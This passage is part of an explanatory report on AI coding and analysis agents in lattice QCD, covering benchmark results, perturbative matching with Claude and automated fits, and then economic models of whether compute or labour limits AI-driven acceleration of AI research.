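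Step 4 exists because a single wrong sign or index can produce code that runs normally but measures the wrong quantity. The model decides what to compute, and conventional software does the algebra. HPQCD divided the work similarly in its two-loop calculation, except that people decided what to compute.

Gao and colleagues tested the system on 70 tasks, using one ensemble with a lattice of $24^3\times72$ points. They compared its output with that of expert-written scripts and counted agreement to about 12 decimal places as a match. A two-point function is a correlator like the B meson's, and in a nonlocal one the quarks are some distance apart. A three-point function has another operator between creation and annihilation, such as the weak current that turns one baryon (a particle made of three quarks) into another.

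| Quantity | Tasks | Matched | Wrong overall sign | Failed | Expert time (hours) | Agent time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson loops | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Local two-point | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4.0 |
| Nonlocal two-point | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Meson three-point | 13 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6.2 |
| Baryon three-point | 15 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 10.9 |
| Total | 70 | 63 | 3 | 4 | | |

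All four failures involved baryon three-point functions, including a basic one, the vector current of the proton. The faulty scripts had passed the automatic checks and the test run, and the errors showed up only in the comparison with the experts' numbers. Gao and colleagues classify the three wrong signs as mismatched conventions. An overall sign does not affect a particle's mass, but it can matter when a result combines several correlators. For example, a wrong relative sign would ruin the near-cancellation in the kaon amplitude $A_2$.

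The expert times are round numbers and look more like estimates than timed trials. The experts also presumably worked without `generate_einsum`, which does much of the hardest part of a baryon calculation, so some of the speed-up may come from that program even if the times are accurate. An expert who used it might need far less than eight hours.

The main test used GPT-5.4 as the language model. When Gao and colleagues replaced it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro and changed nothing else, the number of matches fell from 63 to 56. Baryon three-point functions improved from 10 matches to 13, while meson three-point functions fell from 13 to 7, mainly because the model had specified the wrong quark flavors, an error that a correct contraction program can't fix. Because the pattern of errors changed, a group that switches models can't rely on its experience of where the old one made mistakes.

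### What faster coding does for a whole project

LQCDMaster leaves the lattice algorithms as they were. Once the script exists, the solver, the size of the ensemble and the number of measurements determine how long production takes, as Gao and colleagues say themselves. The gain for a whole project therefore depends on how much of it was coding. If coding takes a fraction $f$ of the time and becomes 44 times faster, as for baryon three-point functions, the formula for a faster solver applies here too:

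$$\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/44}$$

The project goes 1.24 times as fast with $f=0.2$ and 1.96 times as fast with $f=0.5$. An agent that wrote the code instantly would raise these factors only to 1.25 and 2.

None of the 2026 studies measures $f$, and its value depends on whether one counts elapsed time or people's working hours. Faster coding would not have shortened the 15 months of production runs for RBC/UKQCD's 2015 kaon result, for example. Coding probably makes up a larger share of working hours than of elapsed time, because nobody has to attend the runs.

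These gains also assume that nobody has to check the code. Five of the 15 baryon three-point scripts gave a different answer from the expert's, counting the one with the wrong sign, and nothing in the test runs indicated which five. A physicist without reference results would have to check all 15. Suppose that this takes two hours for each eight-hour task:

| Coding as a share of the project | Gain without checking | Gain with two hours of checking per task |
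|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.24 | 1.17 |
| 50% | 1.96 | 1.57 |

Coding and checking together are then only 3.7 times faster than an expert's coding, instead of 44 times. If experts wrote a reference script for every task, as they did for the benchmark, they would use up all the time the agent had saved.

Some checks take much less work. For instance, a program can apply a random gauge transformation, which should leave these correlators unchanged, and catch many errors in the color indices. But a script with the wrong sign or quark flavor would pass this check.

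Researchers are also trying to use AI to reduce computing time. *Towards Precision-Controlled Partonic Structures from First Principles* (He, 2026), a dissertation, added neural networks to the algorithm that updates the gluon field, so that successive configurations resemble each other less. This worked well in a two-dimensional theory far simpler than QCD. If it also worked for QCD, it would speed up the part of the project that coding agents do not affect.

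### Calculations that nobody had coded

Gao and colleagues also argue that the effort of coding affects which quantities physicists study. A simple but unusual idea may take days to program, so physicists stay with the standard quantities unless the payoff is clear in advance. Gao and colleagues call this "exploration bias".

Gao and colleagues' main example is a calculation of how quarks share a meson's momentum. Such calculations usually connect the quark and antiquark with a straight line of gluon links along one axis of the grid. A diagonal line gives more directions on the same ensemble but requires changes throughout the code. The physicists came up with the idea, and LQCDMaster produced a working script within minutes. Gao and colleagues believe that nobody had done this calculation on a lattice before.

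They checked the script against one a person had written independently, so the agent did not remove the need for hand-written code in this case. The results agreed within statistical errors, which is a weaker test than the one in the benchmark. If both scripts made the same measurements on the same configurations, the results should have agreed to many digits.

A second example shows why the coding can become prohibitive. For a simple correlator of a nucleus, the program has to pair every quark at the source with a quark of the same flavor at the sink. With $n_u$ up, $n_d$ down and $n_s$ strange quarks, the number of pairings is

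$$N=n_u!\;n_d!\;n_s!$$

This reproduces the counts that Gao and colleagues give for six systems:

| System | Up, down, strange quarks | Contractions |
|---|---|---|
| Proton | 2, 1, 0 | 2 |
| Deuteron (proton and neutron) | 3, 3, 0 | 36 |
| Triton (proton and two neutrons) | 4, 5, 0 | 2,880 |
| Λ baryon | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Proton and Λ | 3, 2, 1 | 12 |
| Proton, neutron and Λ | 4, 4, 1 | 576 |

Adding one neutron to a deuteron raises the number of Wick contractions from 36 to 2,880. A conventional program such as `generate_einsum` can list these terms, which would be tedious to write out by hand. The language model writes the script around that program so that the physicist doesn't have to.

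The claim of exploration bias is plausible but hard to test, because there is no record of why a calculation was never attempted. Physicists may also have skipped some of these quantities because they did not find them interesting. One new example does not show how often coding was the obstacle.

Easier coding would also make some ideas much easier to try than others, because ideas differ in how much machine time they need. A physicist who wants a different spin matrix in a meson correlator can often reuse existing propagators, so the extra machine time is small. Changing the time between source and sink in a three-point function usually requires computing new propagators. An agent that makes it easy to propose a hundred changes of this second kind could lengthen the queue for machine time.

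With such an agent, RBC/UKQCD might have tried the extra operator $\sigma$ in its kaon calculation sooner. But that calculation also needs disconnected diagrams, in which no quark line joins the source to the sink, and Gao and colleagues say they have not yet tested these systematically. Somebody must also think of an operator before an agent can make it easier to try.

### Matching factors from agents

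Lundstrum, a physicist at Columbia, used Anthropic's Claude models to calculate the factors that convert lattice results for weak decays to the $\overline{\rm MS}$ scheme. He presented three calculations: a one-loop conversion for the ten weak operators in kaon decay, a two-loop conversion for part of the indirect CP-violation parameter $\varepsilon$, and a one-loop conversion for a hypothetical nuclear decay.

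He did not ask Claude for a finished answer. He divided each calculation into short pieces of Mathematica code with outputs that he could check. The one-loop kaon calculation has 12 diagrams, which he drew by hand and gave to Claude as images. The work then went as follows:

1. Claude wrote code that listed the integrals, and FeynCalc, an established package for Feynman diagrams, evaluated them. Lundstrum checked this code by reading it.
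2. The next piece of code combined the saved integrals with the Dirac matrices from each diagram.
3. Another piece expressed the many resulting products of matrices in a standard basis. Lundstrum worked out several examples on paper and required the code to reproduce them.
4. Claude worked out the color factors, which Lundstrum checked by hand, and combined the diagrams for each operator.

He then tested the complete result by checking its divergent terms, which blow up as the number of dimensions returns to four. These terms may depend on the gauge only through a known factor for the quark fields, and they must vanish for matrix products that contain the external momenta. Published calculations also gave their correct values.

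Each of these checks exposed a problem. Claude had used four-dimensional rules for Dirac matrices in some places and general rules in others, treated the matrix $\gamma_5$ inconsistently between steps, and reordered quark fields before Lundstrum told it to. All of these mistakes came from assumptions that his instructions had left unspecified. He found very few of the algebra slips that people make. The errors were in conventions that theorists have to keep consistent throughout such a calculation, and someone who did not already know those conventions could hardly have written better instructions.

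Once the result passed the checks, Lundstrum compared it with that of a collaborator who had done the same calculation without Claude, and the two results agreed completely at the first attempt. This is the strongest validation in any of the four agent studies because it tests the finite terms, which make up the conversion factor, as well as the divergent ones.

The two-loop calculation was harder. It concerns a process in which two weak operators, at different points in space-time, together turn a kaon into its antiparticle. When the two points meet, a new divergence appears, and the conversion factor changes the coefficient of the term that cancels it. Claude wrote code that passed each diagram through a series of existing programs. One program listed the diagrams, others reduced the integrals to a small set, and another numerically evaluated the integrals that had no known formula. Lundstrum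 says the human effort hardly grew with the number of diagrams, because the same verified code could handle hundreds of them.

This time he relied more on checks of the whole result. The strongest divergences had to equal values predicted from the one-loop calculation, and divergences containing a logarithm of the momentum had to cancel. The finite part could not grow faster than the square of the charm-quark mass, and testing this showed that Claude had used two notations for that mass in different sets of diagrams. In the limit of zero external momentum, the finite terms agreed with a calculation published in 2010 by Joachim Brod and Martin Gorbahn.

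A lattice calculation needs the result at nonzero momentum, where confidence in its finite part depends on internal checks. The result also contains numerical integration errors. For one pair of operators, *Two-loop RI/SMOM-$\overline{\text{MS}}$ matching factors for the renormalization of bi-local operators* (2026) lists coefficients with errors between about 0.04% and 3%. A second set of agents could perhaps recalculate every diagram, as a second person did for HPQCD, but two copies of one model might make the same wrong assumption.

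For the third calculation, Lundstrum started a new agent and gave it the instructions and code from the first. This calculation concerned neutrinoless double beta decay, a hypothetical process in which a nucleus emits two electrons and no neutrinos. The diagrams were a subset of those for kaon decay, but the operators were different. The new agent's divergent terms matched published values on the first attempt. The whole calculation took a few hours, but it was closely related to a problem he had already solved. He gives no total time for the first two calculations, so his work does not show how much labor an entirely new one would take.

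Even so, this could remove a constraint, because theorists must still calculate the continuum conversions when the matching is simulated. Lundstrum concludes that one- and two-loop calculations are now "very accessible for the average lattice QCD practitioner". The benefit would be modest for most quantities. For example, the coefficients of the weak operators in $\varepsilon'/\varepsilon$ come from harder continuum diagrams than Lundstrum's. If agents eliminated the error from those coefficients, the total error in the 2020 result would fall only from 8.4 to about 7.6.

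Lundstrum's agents did not attempt lattice diagrams, such as those for the missing two-loop term in NRQCD. These diagrams seem a reasonable next test because they must also pass checks on gauge dependence.

### Fits and extrapolations

LaMET-Agent, which He and colleagues released in September 2026, analyzes existing correlators to obtain quantities that describe how quarks share the momentum of a fast-moving particle. A simulation in imaginary time cannot compute these quantities directly, so physicists compute a related quantity for a particle with large momentum and convert it using large-momentum effective theory (LaMET).

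The language model has a small role by design. Before the run, a user specifies the data, the renormalization scheme and the stages of the analysis in a file, and can discuss changes with the model. During the run, the program calls the model only for choices that depend on the data, such as where a fit should begin, and accepts only answers within set limits. For example, a fit to the long-distance tail of the data must start at 0.5 femtometres or more. Conventional code does all the arithmetic.

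The program then evaluates each fit by a quality score $Q$, roughly the probability that chance alone would produce a fit at least this bad. If no candidate has a $Q$ of at least 0.05, the program can prompt the model for more. If those also fail, it keeps the best candidate and records a warning.

He and colleagues validated the system by repeating four published analyses with the original correlators, two for the distribution of quarks in a pion and one each for related quantities in the pion and the kaon. They judged all four consistent with the published results, but the last two differed greatly in quality:

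| | Pion | Kaon |
|---|---|---|
| Correlator fits that passed | 9 of 9 | 1 of 9 |
| $\chi^2$ per degree of freedom in the correlator fits | 0.10 to 1.35 | 0.88 for the one that passed; median 3.54 for the rest |
| The same in the final extrapolation, at three points | 0.34, 0.43, 0.34 | 5.12, 5.51, 0.78 |

A good fit has a value around 1. The eight failed kaon fits had only one candidate window each, so the model was not the only cause of their poor quality. The final kaon result still agreed with the published one within its errors, which shows that such agreement can be a weak test. Without the published result, a physicist would probably have rejected the kaon analysis.

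A fit can also score well and still be wrong. An excited state distorted RBC/UKQCD's single-operator fit to the energy of two pions, but the fit would probably have passed LaMET-Agent's threshold. People found the error by bringing in other physics and new operators, not by choosing a better fit window.

LaMET-Agent's automatic review of the kaon run reported nine errors, all because the kaon calculation used a renormalization factor from the pion. Using it was correct, because the factor depends on the operator, not the particle. An expert can see this quickly, but a newcomer, whom the system is also meant to help, might not. According to He and colleagues, they still need to compare the system with human experts, try different language models and repeat the runs to see how much the model's choices vary.

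Tan, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Extraction of Collins–Soper Kernel from Lattice QCD*, had given an agent system more freedom in March. The Collins–Soper kernel $K$ describes how the sideways motion of quarks inside a fast particle changes with the energy scale. One can obtain it by comparing the particle at two momenta $P_1$ and $P_2$:

$$K(b,\mu)=\frac{1}{\ln(P_1/P_2)}\,\ln\frac{H(P_2)\,\tilde f(P_1)}{H(P_1)\,\tilde f(P_2)}$$

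Here $b$ is a distance perpendicular to the direction of motion, $\tilde f$ comes from the lattice data, and $H$ comes from perturbation theory. The formula leaves out corrections that shrink as the momenta grow.

Their system, PhysMaster, began with correlators and Wilson loops from an earlier project. It chose the time range for each fit and whether to include one state or two. It then renormalized the data, extended the noisy tail with a formula, and extrapolated to infinite momentum. One agent carried out the steps while a second scored them, and a search procedure decided which alternatives to pursue. Tan and colleagues made at least one important choice themselves, since they say they "let it use" a particular formula for the dependence on $b$. That formula kept the results stable out to 1 femtometre, where the data are very noisy. Some of the apparent precision there comes from the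 formula, and Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on it.

The PhysMaster paper reports that the analysis took hours instead of months. The comparison is not quite fair, because the earlier team had to develop the analysis, while PhysMaster had that team's paper in its library. A person repeating a published analysis on the same data would also need less time than the original team.

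The library also contained the earlier results, and PhysMaster used it to score its intermediate steps. This could have steered the search towards the known answer, so the final agreement is weak evidence that the system would get an unknown answer right. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a study of particle collisions, the agent also reconstructed a published analysis, but its instructions forbade using the published numbers as targets.

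### Why Claude Code failed at one job and Claude succeeded at another

Gao and colleagues gave their 20 simplest tasks to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the PyQUDA documentation but without their notes and contraction program. It produced no script that ran. Yet Lundstrum got two-loop diagrams from Claude models, and that problem is no easier.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) is an outside test of 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, three of them on lattice theories. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. With internet access, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 in the company's standard coding agent. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 in Claude Code, the same agent that had failed on PyQUDA, which makes that failure look even stranger.

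Timing is part of the explanation. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, two months after LQCDMaster appeared, so the earlier test must have used an older model, though Gao and colleagues do not say which one.

The two jobs also draw on different knowledge. Textbooks and decades of papers cover methods for Feynman diagrams, and Lundstrum could rely on mature programs for most of the algebra. Chandra and colleagues found that cutting off the agents' internet access barely changed their scores, and concluded that the models had memorized much of the physics literature. Practical knowledge of lattice code is less public. According to He and colleagues, it is mostly in collaborations' internal code and in choices that papers only summarize. They argue that an agent in this field lacks access to working practice more than it lacks reasoning ability.

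Supervision differed as well. Lundstrum kept correcting Claude and regularly had to remind it to use existing tools instead of writing its own. In the test by Chandra and colleagues, the agents had no help, but they could run their own code and had at least eight hours for each task. Claude Code scored exactly zero on 20 similar tasks, which suggests that it kept running into the same obstacle, perhaps a basic rule of PyQUDA, rather than misunderstanding the physics of each task. A few working examples might have been enough to get it past that obstacle.

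The failure is therefore weak evidence of what a general agent could do with lattice code by October. LQCDMaster is itself a general language model with expert notes and a reliable program for the algebra. He and colleagues also wrote LaMET-Agent with substantial help from general coding agents, including Claude Code. The experts mostly had to add written knowledge, which other groups can use too.

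### Checking as the remaining human work

Nearly all the evidence on the lattice systems comes from the people who built them. The Collins–Soper paper shares five of its eight authors with LQCDMaster, which shares one author with LaMET-Agent. Most of the targets had known answers. Starting with these is sensible, but it measures how well an agent repeats work, while the labor that limits research goes mostly into problems with no answer to compare with.

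How much people have to check then depends on the problem. A correct perturbative calculation must satisfy many known relations, so one physicist can test hundreds of diagrams without reading most of the code. Baryon correlators seem to offer fewer such tests, at least among those that Gao and colleagues automated, and the group concludes that complex cases still need trusted references. Fits are even harder to check, because several choices may be defensible and a fit with an excellent score can still be contaminated by an excited state.

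Chandra and colleagues initially marked several of Astra's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle mistakes in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answer was correct in each of those cases. An agent can therefore help check people's work, but when an agent and an expert disagree, someone still has to find out why.

This checking may soon cost far more than the calculation. Astra's answers cost less than $3 per problem on average. If a postdoc costs roughly $100,000 a year, a day of an expert's time costs about $400, so spending ten minutes reading an answer would cost more than producing it.

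In October 2026, Fleming, Hackett and colleagues proposed in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* that particle theorists share this work. They want common benchmarks to establish which models are good enough for which tasks, and a joint record of what agents did, including their failures and people's corrections. They would organize this on the model of USQCD. They also point out that supercomputer centers grant time in return for promised results, which does not suit agent experiments that may produce nothing useful. Such experiments would also compete with lattice calculations for some of the same machines.

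It would also help to measure how many analyses, and how complex, a small group can complete with agents in a fixed amount of human time, as *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* suggests. This would count the hours people spend on instructions and checking, which a comparison of coding times leaves out. None of the four lattice studies has done this.

People also have to learn how to check agents' work. Chandra and colleagues say that some of their problems would have made good first projects for young researchers until recently, but that supervisors should now assign them only as exercises. Lundstrum recognized Claude's inconsistent conventions because he understood the calculation well enough to test it on paper. The field would therefore have to keep some of this work as training for students and postdocs, even if agents could do it faster.

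## Would research labor limit AI development in the same way?

AI companies use the same kinds of agents to develop AI. The size of the speedup again depends on whether labor or computing is in short supply.

AI research needs labor and computing at different steps. A researcher thinks of a change to a model's design, training data or training method, and writes the code. A computer then trains one or more test models with the change, and a researcher works out whether the difference in the results is real. If it is, the change can go into the large training run for a company's next product. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that researchers have to write the tests that measure performance, build the infrastructure for large experiments and catch bugs during training. A failure at any of these steps can delay the rest.

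*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. It also cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models.

This work has produced better algorithms, which cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of roughly 2.5 each year. That is much faster than Moore's law, which improvements in lattice algorithms roughly matched.

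AI companies have also been able to hire. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading companies doubled or tripled every year in the early 2020s, while the world's AI computing capacity grew about 3.3-fold a year. By comparison, USQCD's membership grew about 3% a year. A company with that much money can relieve a shortage of either input, so the harder question is what happens if labor suddenly grows much faster than computing.

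### A formula for replacing one input with the other

Economists often describe two inputs that can partly replace each other with this formula:

$$Y=\left(\alpha K^{\rho}+(1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},\qquad \sigma=\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$Y$ is the research output, $K$ is the computing available for experiments, and $L$ is the research labor, from people or AI systems. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to computing. $\rho$, which is at most 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other, and $\sigma$ expresses the same thing as an elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimizing company will use $\sigma$% more computing per worker.

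When $\sigma$ is near zero, the two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. Economists call inputs complements when $\sigma$ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. When $\sigma$ is exactly 1, the formula becomes $K^\alpha L^{1-\alpha}$.

Suppose that $\alpha=0.5$ and that computing stays at $K=1$ while labor grows:

| Labor $L$ | Output if $\sigma=0.5$ | Output if $\sigma=1$ | Output if $\sigma=2$ |
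|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

For $\sigma=0.5$, $\rho$ is −1, and a hundred times the labor raises output to $1/(0.5+0.005)=1.98$. No amount of labor can raise it above 2. The same formula gives the overall speed-up of a program in which only one part gets faster, with $L$ as the speed-up of that part. For $\sigma=2$, $\rho$ is 0.5, and a hundred times the labor raises output to $(0.5+0.5\times10)^2\approx30$. In this case, output has no upper limit as labor increases.

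The second row shows why $\sigma$ is hard to measure. When labor doubles, the outputs for $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=2$ differ by only about 10%, so a company could observe the effects of ordinary hiring for years and still not know how a hundredfold increase in labor would affect output.

Even when $\sigma$ is below 1, the limit may be far away. The highest possible output is $\alpha^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}K$, which is 2 for $\sigma=0.5$ but 512 for $\sigma=0.9$.

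### One set of data and two opposite estimates

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate $\sigma$ for AI research. By an intelligence explosion they mean explosive growth in the quality of algorithms, which could happen if AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. They put the formula above, as research effort $F$, into an equation for the rate at which algorithms improve:

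$$\dot A=\theta A^{\phi}F(K,L)^{\lambda}$$

Here $A$ is the quality of the algorithms, and $\theta$ is a constant. The exponent $\phi$ describes whether past progress makes further progress easier or harder. $\lambda$ is at most 1 because people working in parallel can duplicate each other's efforts.

Suppose AI systems can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms then let the company run more of them on the same chips, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, an explosion needs $\phi+\lambda>1$, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the fixed supply of computing caps $F$, and an explosion needs $\phi>1$. But if $\phi$ were above 1, a constant number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which they find fairly implausible.

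They collected 27 observations, each for one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Staff numbers came from a business database, wages from financial statements and job postings, and the price of computing from the rental rates of graphics processors. They then looked at how the amount of computing per employee changed as computing became cheaper relative to wages. They did this in two versions, and got these values of $\sigma$ with their standard errors:

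| Data | Baseline version | Frontier-experiments version |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 ± 0.34 | −0.10 ± 0.18 |
| From 2020 on | 1.49 ± 0.67 | −0.77 ± 0.46 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 ± 0.56 | −0.01 ± 0.28 |
| Other computing prices | 0.89 ± 0.10 | −0.13 ± 0.12 |

The baseline version measures research computing in arithmetic operations. The operations became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies responded by spending a growing share of their money on them, as one would expect if computing and labor were substitutes.

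The frontier-experiments version counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to hiring a researcher, even as chips became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share on experiments, so in this version labor does not seem to replace them at all. The estimated $\sigma$ is −0.10, and although the formula does not allow negative values, this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

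There is a decent argument for the frontier-experiments version. If the baseline were right, accounting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it clearly did. However, this version depends on the weakest part of the data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they set it to a third of training computing for every company and year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, the number of frontier experiments in their data therefore never changes. Once they hold training computing fixed, only the number of employees can vary, and the estimate mostly describes how hiring followed wages.

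Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing goes to experiments, which implies a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two figures may be based on different definitions of research, but they differ by a factor of 27. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the baseline estimate, but a ratio that changed over the years could bias both estimates.

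The baseline version also has a problem, shown in the last row of the table, where a different way of calculating computing prices lowers $\sigma$ to 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar, though in their theory an explosion is plausible when $\sigma$ is above 1 and implausible when it is below 1. The difference may matter less in practice than in theory, because with $\alpha=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.89$, research effort could still rise about 300-fold before reaching its ceiling.

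Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and computing and compare their progress. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Their answers would come close to identifying the binding constraint, which nobody has done systematically for lattice QCD either. They would reveal much less about $\sigma$, because $\sigma$ makes little difference when an input only doubles.

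### Whether computing would stop a rapid acceleration

People who expect computing to bind argue that ideas eventually have to be tried out in large experiments, however many researchers there are to think of them. Results from small models can also mislead. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that better pretraining algorithms gave a gain of about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. If many improvements pay off only at large scale, a company needs more computing just to benefit from its researchers' ideas. They illustrate this with a deliberately extreme formula for AI capabilities:

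$$C=\min(A,T)\cdot T$$

Here $T$ is the computing used for training. With $T=10$, improving the algorithms from $A=5$ to $A=10$ doubles $C$ from 50 to 100, but further improvement has no effect until $T$ grows. Similarly, the HISQ action did not benefit bottom-quark calculations until very fine grids were available.

However, Whitfill and Wu mention that researchers can get more out of the same computing by choosing and designing experiments more carefully, or by extrapolating from small ones. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size predicts the full-size result, a company can run a thousand experiments with the computing it would need for one at full size. This advantage does not affect their conditions for an explosion if it stays constant. But if AI systems became better than people at extrapolating, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new chips. Lattice physicists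 can take the formula for an extrapolation from an effective theory, whereas people developing AI mostly have to rely on observed trends.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on computing mixed. It is more confident about diminishing returns, citing estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. A value above 1 means that growth in AI labor would outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The estimates assume that AI does all the research, and they do not settle whether a fixed supply of chips would limit progress. The paper also cites theoretical work in which hard-to-automate tasks do not prevent an intelligence explosion, provided that automation advances fast enough elsewhere.

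*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) examines whether people can still limit research when AI systems do most of the work. It models research as many complementary tasks. Technology can make AI labor more efficient, so that each chip supplies more of it, or more capable, so that a smaller share of tasks requires people. Because the tasks are complements, adding AI labor to those already automated brings diminishing returns, so capability should matter more as the human tasks become the constraint. The model omits computing for experiments, so it cannot show whether chips would become the limit before people do.

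### What AI companies report about their own research

The most direct evidence comes from AI companies' own measurements. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. The index uses a scale from the research organization Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, an AI system does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic says that Claude "leads" at this level.

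By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages. It also counted about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used platform.

In the Bloomberg report *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls this the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The change is fast, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly it gets done. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger, because Claude presumably speeds up the AL3 work too. It could also be smaller, because supervision takes time and agents may do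 some work that nobody would have bothered with before.

Anthropic has found that human review of code has become the constraint as Claude writes more of it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Lattice physicists who use agents face the same problem when checking the agents' work.

Anthropic has also considered a future in which shortages of energy and chips slow progress, but The Decoder reports that the company thinks this unlikely because its trends show no flattening so far. Those trends are weak evidence about whether a shortage of computing would slow progress, because the supply of chips grew throughout the period. They don't show what would happen if labor grew a hundredfold and chips did not.

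In mid-August, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent labor for every one of human labor. Before June, the agents had run for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. The heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000 a day.

People also intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used another agent to judge success and excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of what the agents wrote. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but the available computing had also grown, so the agents may not account for all of the increase.

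OpenAI calls computing "another gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink. Its report includes something close to the queue test. On August 7, OpenAI imposed security restrictions on work with its new model, Astra. Over the following week, researchers allocated 59% less computing to models of this class but 17% more to other models, offsetting about 85% of the decline. They therefore had other uses for most of the computing. But like USQCD's full queues, this does not show whether another researcher would have been worth more than additional computing.

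Spending data could answer that question better for AI than for lattice QCD, because AI companies pay for both experiments and research staff. Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a company minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If such a company spent 60% of its research budget on experiments and 30% on people, it would expect 1% more experiments to help twice as much as 1% more staff. But companies do not publish these shares, and Cunningham and colleagues found no spending data for AI agents.

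### Are the gains large enough to sustain themselves?

Even if AI speeds up research, the effect could fade as ideas become harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would instead keep accelerating without any growth in human labor or computing. Their condition is

$$r\;\varepsilon_{R,C}\;\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

where each factor describes one step of a loop:

- The return to research, $r$, is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They estimate that both roughly triple every year, so $r\approx1$.
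- $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ describes how much better algorithms improve AI systems. They measure capabilities with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, and estimate a value of 6.5. At that rate, tripling efficiency adds about 7 points.
- $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ describes how much each additional point raises research effort. Nobody has measured it properly.

The condition holds if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is greater than $1/6.5\approx0.15$, meaning a model one point better would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 is one point above Opus 4.7.

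Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual gain. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound rate of 9% per point. Reaching the threshold of 15% per point would have required a more than ninefold gain.

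The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2–4% per point. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside review of an Anthropic risk report, also warns that staff rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. The reviewers still think Anthropic's argument overlooks that AI could substantially speed up research well before automating all of it.

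The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain, because estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows range from about threefold to tenfold a year. At tenfold, with research effort still tripling, $r$ would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, so the reported 9% would exceed it. The conclusion that AI has not yet reached a self-sustaining acceleration therefore depends on choosing the slower estimate, discounting the staff survey, or both. Discounting the survey seems reasonable, but 9% is an average over more than a year, and the latest models probably add more per point than the earlier ones did. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* takes a similar view, that the gains are still below the threshold but probably approaching it.

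An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose that training depends on two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI improves only one of them:

$$\frac1A=\frac1{A_1}+\frac1{A_2}$$

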